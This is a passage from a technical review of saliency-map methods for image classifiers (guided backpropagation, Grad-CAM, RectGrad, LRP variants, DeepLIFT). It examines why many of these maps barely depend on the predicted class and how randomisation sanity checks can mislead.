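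DeconvNet behaves differently because it ignores which filters are on. The average over all filters is zero, so in a random network without pooling DeconvNet also produces noise. Max-pooling largely corrects this because the largest value in a window usually comes from a unit that is on, so sending the signal back through the switches selects much the same units as the forward mask. The match is imperfect, which might explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures. This explanation also fits what Springenberg and colleagues had seen four years earlier, when DeconvNet failed on their network without switches but guided backpropagation worked.

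### What carries over to trained networks

The theorem assumes random filters, so it does not apply directly to trained ones. Nie and colleagues extend it with two observations about VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers.

A trained network's filters cover only some directions, so some patches activate few filters and disappear from the guided map. Edge-detecting filters, for example, remove flat areas of background. The map is therefore a partial copy of the image, and the convolutional layers determine which parts remain.

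Nie and his co-authors also compared the incoming weights of two units in the first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms. They infer that a backward pass from any unit in that layer gives nearly the same picture, F(x). If so, the map for any class is a sum of many copies of F(x) with positive weights, which is again F(x) after rescaling. This inference is the weakest part of the theory, because two units can have the same histogram of weights but have their large weights on different features. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on experiments.

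The most direct experiment measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, compared the maps for each image's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes on the same architecture. The average correlation was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the gradient. The gradient's correlation is still not small, and Khakzar and colleagues remark that its maps for different classes also looked alike for many images.

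Another experiment by Nie and his co-authors is less convincing. They altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The guided map hardly changed, while the gradient map changed a great deal, which they took as evidence that the gradient depends on the class. But the SmoothGrad researchers had found that gradients also fluctuate under imperceptible changes that leave the label alone. Without a comparison using such a change, the experiment shows only that the guided map is stable.

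They also mixed trained and random layers. As they loaded trained weights into more convolutional layers, starting from the input, the guided map lost more of the background. Once those layers were trained, using trained or random fully connected layers made almost no difference. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. This agrees with the corrected sanity checks in *When Explanations Lie*, in which guided maps were insensitive to the last layer but sensitive to the early ones. At first glance, the guided maps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour, but they left out some of the background. A guided map therefore contains information about the trained network, but mostly about its feature detectors, which all the classes share.

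### Guided Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) multiplies guided maps by a map that depends on the class, in an attempt to make the result depend on it too. The class-dependent map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16, so it can locate a cat but can't show which details made it a "tiger cat". The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and ears and leaves out the dog beside it.

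The researchers tested Guided Grad-CAM by showing 43 online workers maps, each made for one of the two objects in a photograph, and asking them to identify the object. The workers chose correctly 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone. Multiplying the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map therefore makes it more specific to a class.

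But the improvement comes entirely from the coarse factor. The product is C(class) × G, where C is the coarse map and G is the guided map, which is nearly the same for every class. Dividing the product for "tiger cat" by the product for "boxer" cancels G and leaves only the ratio of two enlarged 14 by 14 grids. The classes can therefore differ only at the resolution of those grids, about 16 pixels. Selvaraju and his co-authors describe the stripes as important for predicting "tiger cat", which may well be true. But the map would look much the same if the network had relied on the ears, as long as the coarse map covered the whole head.

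### RectGrad

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) modified the guided rule. They suspected that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs. Their method, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), passes the backward signal R through a unit only if a·R exceeds a threshold τ, where a is the unit's activation. In each layer, τ is set to a percentile of these products. The method then multiplies the result by the input and drops negative values. With τ = 0, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation times the input.

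As evidence for their suspicion, they replaced one corner of every training image with random noise and trained a network on the result. The gradient map was not zero in that corner, although the noise was useless for the task, and they concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful. This does not quite follow, because the noise may still slightly affect the network's output, in which case a non-zero derivative is correct.

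RectGrad's maps are sparse and attractive. Setting the threshold at any percentile from 20 to 80 gave nearly the same map, because most activations are zero and so the threshold was too. Above the 95th percentile, only a few details remained, such as the spots on a butterfly's wing. The researchers argued that the theorem of Nie and colleagues does not cover their rule. They also showed that RectGrad's maps changed when an imperceptible change to the input altered the predicted class, but this test has the same gap as the panda experiment.

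On the small network, the products a·R are 3, −2 and 0 for class A and 6, −1 and 0 for class B. Any threshold from 0 to just under 3 keeps only the first hidden unit. After multiplication by the input, the maps are (2, 1) for A and (4, 2) for B, both proportional to the image.

Khakzar and colleagues found the same on VGG-16. RectGrad's maps barely depended on the class, with an average correlation of 0.99 between those for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes, as high as for guided backpropagation. They were also just as insensitive to random weights. Letting large negative products pass as well as large positive ones lowered the correlation to 0.72. Kim and colleagues had considered a similar change but rejected it, partly because the resulting maps often missed the object's distinctive features or highlighted the background. They also argued that a unit which lowers the winning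 score should not count as important.

### What a guided map can still show

There is a good case for using guided maps for their original purpose, which is to show what excites a unit. In one example from Zeiler and Fergus, the image patches that most excited a particular unit seemed to have little in common, but the DeconvNet pictures showed that it responded to the grass in the background. The researchers also slid a grey square across the image and recorded a feature map's activity, which dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the DeconvNet picture. This drop is evidence from the network's behaviour that the pictures show what a unit responds to.

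The same experiment shows that this is far from explaining a classification. In one photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the score for the correct class depended on the dog. In another, the strongest feature responded to the lettering on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

Even for single units, the evidence is limited, because Springenberg and colleagues illustrated each filter with the ten patches that excited it most, and those patches show much about the filter without any backward pass. A better test would compare maps for different units on the same patch. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) credits Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* with showing that some backpropagation-based maps barely distinguish one unit from another.

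Guided maps may also help people compare whole networks. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by an average of 1.00 from guided maps alone, and by 1.27 from Guided Grad-CAM. The workers evidently saw a difference that matched the networks' accuracy, but it is less clear that they saw better reasoning, since AlexNet's large stride alone causes visible artefacts.

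*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps more generally, arguing that they represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores of the inputs. It also notes that they have helped to detect spurious correlations. The argument is plausible if "used" means that the information reached the upper layers, but the sanity checks established that guided maps cannot show how that information counted towards a class.

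People still use guided maps for that harder question. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies guided backpropagation to heart recordings and interprets the result as how relevant each part of the signal is to a particular class score. The experiments on photographs give a strong reason to compare the maps for different classes before relying on them, though they do not prove that this interpretation fails for heart recordings.

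## Relevance rules that favour positive evidence

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also replaces the ordinary backward pass. It sends the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. LRP includes several rules, and some popular ones pass on only positive contributions. These rules produce clean maps, but in deep image networks the maps hardly depend on the class.

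### Dividing up the class score

In LRP, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. If input i has the value xᵢ and reaches unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The fractions for each unit add up to 1, so in a network without bias terms, the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. This property is called conservation.

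In the small network at the input (2, 1), class A scores 1·3 − 2·1 = 1, so the first hidden unit receives a relevance of 3 and the second −2. The first unit computed 2 + 1, so it passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The second computed 2 − 1, so its relevance of −2 splits into −4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Summing the contributions to each input gives the map (−2, 3), which is the elementwise product of the gradient (−1, 3) and the input.

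The same thing happens in any ReLU network without bias terms. Suppose a unit's relevance equals its value times its gradient gⱼ, as it does at the output, where the gradient is 1. Units that are off have no relevance to pass on. If a unit is on, its value equals the weighted sum in the denominator, so the two cancel, which leaves Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. That sum is the gradient that backpropagation computes for unit i, so Rᵢ is again a value times a gradient, and the argument repeats one layer down.

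The basic rule therefore produces grainy maps, as the gradient does, and it is unstable wherever the weighted sum in its denominator is close to zero. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this instability, but its maps for deep networks are still grainy.

### Keeping only the positive contributions

The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β · (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁻) · Rⱼ.

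Here ⁺ keeps the positive contributions and ⁻ keeps the negative ones. Montavon and colleagues give the constraints α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0, which preserve the total relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, class A's score of 1 is split into 2 for the first hidden unit and −1 for the second. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends this setting for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

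Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative part. In the small network, the first hidden unit then gets the whole score for either class, since it is the only active unit with a positive output weight. The maps are (0.67, 0.33) for class A and (3.33, 1.67) for class B. Both are proportional to the image (2, 1), so they look identical after rescaling. The second hidden unit, through which x₁ counts against class A, has no influence on either map.

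Deep Taylor Decomposition also arrives at the positive-only rule, but derives it differently, by approximating each unit's relevance with a linear function around a point where the unit's output is zero. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) objected that the derivation assumes a unit's relevance equals its activation, which they argued is true only at the last layer. They also proved that under this assumption the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion lead to the same rule, so a better approximation would not change the maps.

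Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, started from a model of human visual attention and defined a random walk from the output down towards the image. At each unit, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability proportional to the input's value times its weight, and never follows a negative weight. A location's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. As *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes, this method is the same as LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer.

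Zhang and his co-authors left out negative weights because they assumed that a unit's activation is never negative and rises with confidence that some feature is present. Under that assumption, a negative weight can only suppress the unit above, so it doesn't help identify which visible features excited that unit. The rule is sensible for a single layer, but repeating it over many layers causes problems.

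### Why the map stops depending on the class

One step of the positive-only rule multiplies a layer's relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a full backward pass multiplies it by a long product of such matrices. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf proved that, under mild conditions, the product approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors. For any starting vector v,

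Cv = (γᵀv) · c.

The bracket is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c. The later layers, which supply v, can change the map's strength or sign but not its pattern.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. It uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two perpendicular vectors that represent the relevance of two classes at a late layer. Each multiplication by the matrix moves the relevance back one layer.

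| Multiplications | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Dividing the matrix by 3 would make each column add up to 1, as conservation requires, without changing any of the angles. Conservation also fixes γ, because if c and every column of the product each add up to 1, then every entry of γ is 1. The map is then c times the total relevance, so the class affects the map only through its score.

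By contrast, the rotation matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) turns both starting vectors by about 37 degrees, so they stay perpendicular however often one repeats it. Every rotation of the plane, apart from a full turn, needs a negative entry. But a matrix with negative entries can still bring the vectors towards a single line. Repeatedly applying the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) pushes them towards opposite directions, which gives the same map with its signs reversed.

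The proof is geometric. In a product of two non-negative matrices, each column is a mixture of the first matrix's columns with no negative weights, so it lies inside the cone that those columns span. The cone narrows with each further matrix. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit, and it excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two perpendicular columns. The second exclusion is necessary because the identity matrix, for example, has no negative entries but keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1) apart however many times it is applied.

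Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters as much as the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. Convolutions slow convergence because two units in distant parts of the image share no inputs. Their columns are therefore perpendicular, and their relevance mixes only as the regions they draw on grow and overlap.

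### Experiments on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on 200 validation images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. The small network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

One experiment compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, with all the trained weights left in place. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were so alike that the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of its absolute values) was 0.000371.

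They then measured convergence directly by passing two random relevance vectors back from a late layer towards the image and recording the cosine similarity between them along the way. Five random vectors for each image gave 1,000 paths. Every modified rule they tested except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99. On the small network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, so even six layers were enough for the vectors to converge almost completely.

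The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. Raising the values to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. Under the αβ-rule, cleaner maps thus seem to come with lower class sensitivity.

Gu and colleagues had already found that LRP maps on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were almost identical for an image's three highest-scoring classes and for a random group of ten others. They attributed this to the on-off pattern of the ReLUs and the switches in the max-pooling layers, which are the same for every class. That cannot be the main cause, because the ordinary gradient uses the same pattern and switches, yet its maps differ much more between classes.

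Class insensitivity is easy to overlook because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and a map that marks this object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain. The defect may be harmless for some purposes. Researchers have used the positive-only rule to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, and Sixt and colleagues accept that local, low-level features may be enough for this task, because they predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence.

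### PatternAttribution and DeepLIFT

PatternAttribution makes a different change to the backward pass. Its inventors reasoned that a layer's input h is a mixture of signal and distracting noise, and that a unit's weights w partly serve to cancel the noise. They therefore estimated the direction of the signal from data:

a = cov[h]w / (wᵀ cov[h]w),

where cov[h] is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The backward pass then uses each weight times the matching entry of a. The covariance comes from many other images, so this is an external prior even though nobody chose its values by hand.

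Multiplying by a covariance matrix pulls vectors towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the patterns for different units in a layer tend to point the same way. For almost all the VGG-16 patterns, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest, so one direction dominated. PatternAttribution's maps converged in the experiments, though more slowly than with the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that the method must converge, and they studied only one set of patterns.

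DeepLIFT was the only modified rule to pass their tests, if one counts basic LRP as a gradient method. It compares the image with a reference input, such as a blurred copy, and explains the difference between the two scores. Like the αβ-rule, it keeps positive and negative relevance apart, but it lets each turn into the other. The positive relevance of a lower layer is, apart from a mask,

(positive weights × positive relevance above) + (negative weights × negative relevance above).

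The positive-only rule lacks the second term. If a feature suppresses a unit that counts against the class, the feature is evidence for the class, and DeepLIFT scores it as such.

To check that this mixing was responsible, the researchers removed it, so that relevance passed only through weights of the same sign. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge. The chain of negative matrices does not prevent convergence, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. Numerical problems spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50, but the results otherwise matched the prediction.

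Comparing DeepLIFT with the positive-only rule is useful for anyone who distrusts external priors in general. DeepLIFT requires someone to choose a reference input, while the positive-only rule, once fixed, needs only the network and the image. Of the two, however, only DeepLIFT produces a map that responds to the class.

### Different rules for different layers

LRP's developers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity, and they usually remedy it with a composite of several rules. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard composite, which applies the basic rule or LRP-ε to the fully connected layers near the output and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. It often also applies a "flat" rule at the input, which spreads each unit's relevance evenly over its inputs.

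The test divided the share of positive relevance inside the box around the labelled object by the share of the image that the box covers, so an even spread scores 1. It used about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC, many of which show several kinds of object, and 50,000 from ImageNet.

| Method | PASCAL VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 2.716 | 1.902 |
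| Basic rule | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |
| Positive-only rule | 1.486 | 1.609 |

To check that the networks relied on the labelled objects, Kohlbrenner and his co-authors covered either the object or everything else with the average colour. The class score fell more sharply when they covered the object, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the composite's advantage on ImageNet comes mainly from small objects. Without the correction for box size, the composite places 71.4 per cent of its positive relevance in the box, and guided backpropagation places 71.0 per cent there.

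Sarpong and Commey go further and describe composites as empirically more faithful than any single rule. They also warn that some LRP rules assign relevance to inputs that do not affect the function's output. The flat rule can do this because it does not use the weights.

In the randomisation test, Sixt and colleagues found that the composite maps of VGG-16 changed only by local brightening and dimming of the same image structure. Relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align as soon as the αβ-rule applied. The upper layers can therefore determine which region is highlighted but not the details within it. Guided Grad-CAM is similar, since all its class information comes from the coarse Grad-CAM factor.

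On ResNet-50, the composite did not solve the problem even at that coarse level. This network has a single fully connected layer, and the next layer in the backward pass is an averaging layer that sends the same vector to every location. The last convolutional grid is only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 kernels are enough to mix the relevance across the whole image.

A newer rule, LRP-γ, replaces each weight w with w + γ·max(w, 0). Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule, and increasing γ moves it gradually toward the positive-only rule. For class A in the small network, the basic rule assigns 3 to the first hidden unit and −2 to the second. With γ = 1, these values become 1.5 and −0.5, so negative evidence still counts, but less.

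### Subtracting the map of the other classes

Another remedy keeps the positive-only rule and subtracts what the classes have in common. Zhang and colleagues created an opposite for each output unit, such as "non-elephant" for "elephant", by reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights. They subtracted the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and kept the positive part. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain elephant map also marked the zebra, while the contrastive map concentrated on the elephant.

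Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to LRP. One of their two versions spreads the target's score evenly over all the other classes and subtracts the resulting map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) writes this as a single starting vector, with the target's score z for the target and −z/(N − 1) for each of the N − 1 other classes. These values add up to zero, and a fully converged product returns c times the total relevance, so this vector removes the shared picture c exactly and leaves only what had not yet converged.

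In the two-class example, the maps after three steps are (14, 13) and (13, 14), or (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519) after dividing each by its total. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.037, −0.037). The difference points to the right class, but it is small and shrinks by a factor of three with every further layer. Rescaling makes it visible again but does not restore the lost detail.

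Gu and his co-authors also tested the maps by replacing a 9 by 9 patch around the highest point with average pixel values and recording how far the class score fell. On AlexNet, the average drop was 0.162 for LRP and 0.209 for the better contrastive version. On VGG-16, the gap was smaller, with drops of 0.371 and 0.391, and guided backpropagation had the largest drop at 0.448. They acknowledged that their maps for similar classes still look alike.

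Sixt and colleagues agree that the contrastive form of Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to the class, but note that it changes only the last fully connected layer. The maps would lose their class sensitivity again if there were more fully connected layers below it. *When Explanations Lie* suggests passing negative relevance backwards through the whole network, as DeepLIFT does. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) gives this advice some support. It redefines the contributions to avoid dividing by values near zero, and finds that pixels with negative contributions also matter to the decision and help locate the object.

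### The developers' reply and LRP for transformers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's original developers, answered the criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argued that randomisation tests are unsuitable for ranking methods, and pointed to LRP's strong results in tests that hide the highest-scoring regions. Their reply is about random weights, so it does not address the most damaging experiment, in which Sixt and his co-authors kept the network fully trained and changed only the class whose map they requested.

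Binder and his co-authors also no longer used positive-only LRP for their own VGG-16 pictures. They applied the basic rule in the fully connected layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 across the layers. The theorem does not cover this mixture of rules, because the resulting matrices can contain negative entries.

LRP needed new rules for transformers because of their attention layers, which mix information between words or image patches, and their normalisation layers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early versions applied LRP inside the attention blocks but left out the blocks between them. A later version, AttnLRP, covers the whole network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a closely related scheme in one backward pass, as input times gradient with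 modified derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) likewise treats LRP as a development of input times gradient that aims for conservation and numerical stability.

This line of work builds on LRP-ε, which keeps negative contributions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect these maps to ignore the class. But the αβ-rule with α = 2 also has negative entries and still converged, so only a measurement on the transformer itself can show whether its maps depend on the class.

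### SplitLRP

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, provide an unintended test of the theorem. They rewrote a trained ReLU network f as the difference of two networks, f = g − h, in which all the weights are non-negative. Both parts are convex, and both are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. The construction rests on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

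Each unit then has a pair of values whose difference is its original value, so no prediction changes. In the small network at (2, 1), class A's score of 1 becomes 11 − 10 and class B's score of 5 becomes 9 − 4. The pair is useful because it still holds information when the original unit is off. At this input, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is 0, but its pair is (2, 2).

SplitLRP applies LRP-ε to the rewritten network, starting from the positive part of the class output. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps before and after. The signed rank correlation was between 0.999 and 1.000 in all four configurations, and the HOG correlation was at least 0.994. For gradient times input on the original network, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.31.

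On SSIM alone, however, SplitLRP would seem more sensitive than gradient times input, because its SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.62 for gradient times input. A change in the overall strength of a map, the only kind of change that a rank-1 product allows, could explain the discrepancy because it lowers SSIM but leaves the ranking of the pixels intact.

Zimmermann and Loho attribute the insensitivity to exploding gradients. With only non-negative weights, nothing cancels, so the values become enormous, and changes to the final layers barely affect the relevance that reaches the image. This explanation is probably incomplete because, as they note, LRP normalises the relevance in every layer, so its total cannot explode. The theorem of Sixt and colleagues offers a more direct explanation, since LRP-ε is practically the positive-only rule when weights are non-negative.

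Their other new methods fit this explanation. SplitGrad uses the gradients of the two parts, but at each layer it subtracts a multiple of the product of the absolute weight matrices, which reintroduces negative numbers. Its rank correlations after the same randomisation ranged from 0.15 to 0.71.

SplitLRP still did well at locating objects. In the pointing game, which measures how often a map's highest point falls on the labelled object, one configuration scored 87.1 per cent, compared with 68.0 per cent for the better of two LRP-γ maps of the original network. The same configuration had a rank correlation of 0.999 after randomisation.

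LRP-ε on the original VGG-16 is nearly the same as gradient times input, whose pixel ranking changed almost completely in this test. On the rewritten network, LRP-ε gave a ranking that hardly changed. The two networks compute the same function, so the difference must come from rewriting it with non-negative weights.

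## What the randomisation tests can and cannot show

Much of the case against guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP comes from comparing maps before and after randomising the network's weights. Researchers have since criticised how these tests treat signs, which images they use, how they score similarity and in what order they randomise the layers. Few of them dispute the principle that a map should depend on the weights.

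### Signs and black pixels

The argument about signs began before the final version of the sanity checks. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights produce much the same maps as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that for Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent, this result came from taking absolute values and including pixels whose score is zero in any network.

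With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two networks' maps of the same image share many zeros. Ranking the pixels by absolute value puts these zeros at the bottom of both rankings.

For example, suppose that eight of ten pixels are black, and that the other two score 1 and 2 in one map and 2 and 1 in the other. On those two pixels the maps disagree completely and the rank correlation is −1. Over all ten pixels it is 0.975, because both maps rank the black pixels below the bright ones. In general, if two large maps without negative values share a fraction k of zeros and are otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is about

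ρ = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²).

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80 per cent are.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on a small convolutional network for MNIST and averaged the results over 50 images. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. The black pixels' zero scores distort the correlation little in that case, because they rank between the positive and negative scores. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off near 0.4.

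They also explained why it stopped there. If the gradients are effectively random, the map is the image multiplied by a random vector, and a bright pixel tends to get a large score whatever its gradient is. They simulated pairs of such products and found an average correlation of 0.424.

The way maps are displayed also affects what a randomisation test shows. Sundararajan and Taly displayed positive and negative scores separately, and parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the layers were randomised. The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. This total shrank towards zero during the cascade, but rescaling every map to full brightness hides the change.

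The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Adebayo and colleagues reported signed and unsigned correlations in the full paper, and on photographs the signed one fell to about zero almost at once. Few pixels of a colour photograph are exactly black, so shared zeros cannot be the main reason the object's outline survived in those maps. Multiplying by the input explains it better. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, also concluded that the multiplier carries the structure of the input into the map, so the maps look similar whatever the weights are.

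Integrated Gradients therefore passes the randomisation test when someone compares or displays signed scores. Sundararajan and Taly claimed no more than that. They tested one method on MNIST and wrote that they had not shown such methods to be trustworthy.

### One object per image

If the saliency maps for a trained network and a random one both highlight the digit in an MNIST image, both maps may be right, because the digit is the only thing there. The similarity would then come from the image, not from a defect in the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected the same problem with ImageNet, where most photographs show one centred object.

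They described the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The variables are the task T, the network M (trained or random), the image X and the map S. The map depends on the network and the image, so arrows run from M and X to S. The task determines what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses, so arrows also run from T to M and X. This creates a "back-door path", M ← T → X → S, through which the network and the map can be associated even if the network has no effect on the map.

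The standard remedy is to hold the common cause fixed, compute the difference for each task separately, and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test uses only the ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld argued that other tasks are just as legitimate and designed some in which the correct map would differ from a plain picture of the object.

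In the simplest experiment, the bottom half of each image was deleted in a random 50% of the MNIST images, and a network was trained to detect the deletion. An intact digit is a valid input both for this task and for ordinary digit recognition. For intact digits, the trained network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

In another experiment, each MNIST image contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

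The most realistic task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs. One came from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and "banana", and the other from a second group that included "baboon" and "payphone". The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so the network had to ignore the other one. A pretrained ResNet18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy after further training on these pairs. Its guided maps highlighted the espresso and left out the other photograph. The maps of a random network and of the pretrained ResNet18 without further training highlighted both photographs.

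These results refute the claim that guided maps do not depend on the network at all. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged the differences by looking at example maps, and they compared networks that differed in all their layers. Sixt and colleagues had already shown, by running the cascade with corrected code, that guided maps change when the early layers change. Training on the pairs probably altered the feature detectors, so they responded less to baboons and payphones. None of these experiments tested the more damaging finding that guided maps stay the same when only the last layer changes.

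A fairer test of class sensitivity would use one trained network and an image with two objects that the network can recognise. Selvaraju and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with online workers, who picked the right object only 44 per cent of the time from guided maps alone. A lack of other objects in the picture cannot explain this poor result.

The broader point, that results on one kind of task may not hold on another, has more support. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the checks on text classifiers and found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tested guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, with and without noise averaging, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. The outcome depended more on the network than on the saliency method and also varied between classes.

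Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on that network. But they worry that almost any method can pass the randomisation tests on a suitable task, so the tests may be too weak to show that one method is better than another.

### How noise improves the scores

The checks reward low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and noise is an easy way to get it. Binder and colleagues proved this for SSIM, which for two patches A and B is

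SSIM = (2·mean(A)·mean(B) + C₁) / (mean(A)² + mean(B)² + C₁) × (2·cov(A, B) + C₂) / (var(A) + var(B) + C₂).

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first fraction is never greater than 1. If the patches are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero, so SSIM is at most

C₂ / (var(A) + var(B) + C₂).

For maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual value of C₂ is 0.0009. If both patches have a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.011. With a covariance of 0.02, which means a correlation of 0.5, the second fraction would be 0.51. No method whose maps have a non-negative covariance can beat one that prints unrelated noise. (A slightly negative covariance, −0.00045 in this example, would bring SSIM to exactly zero.)

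Rank correlation has the same weakness, and so does the mean squared difference between maps after dividing each map by its root mean square. This difference is about 2 for two unrelated maps with averages near zero, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients scored close to 2 in the experiments of Binder et al.

Noise can help a method pass a randomisation test even if it makes up only part of the map. Suppose a map is the sum of a pattern that does not depend on the weights and noise that changes with them. If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is only 0.1. The method seems to pass comfortably, although only the noise responded to the weights.

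Gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain the gradient's excellent scores on this test. In the 2023 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues add a warning that tuning a saliency method to score well on the test may lead to choosing the noisiest settings.

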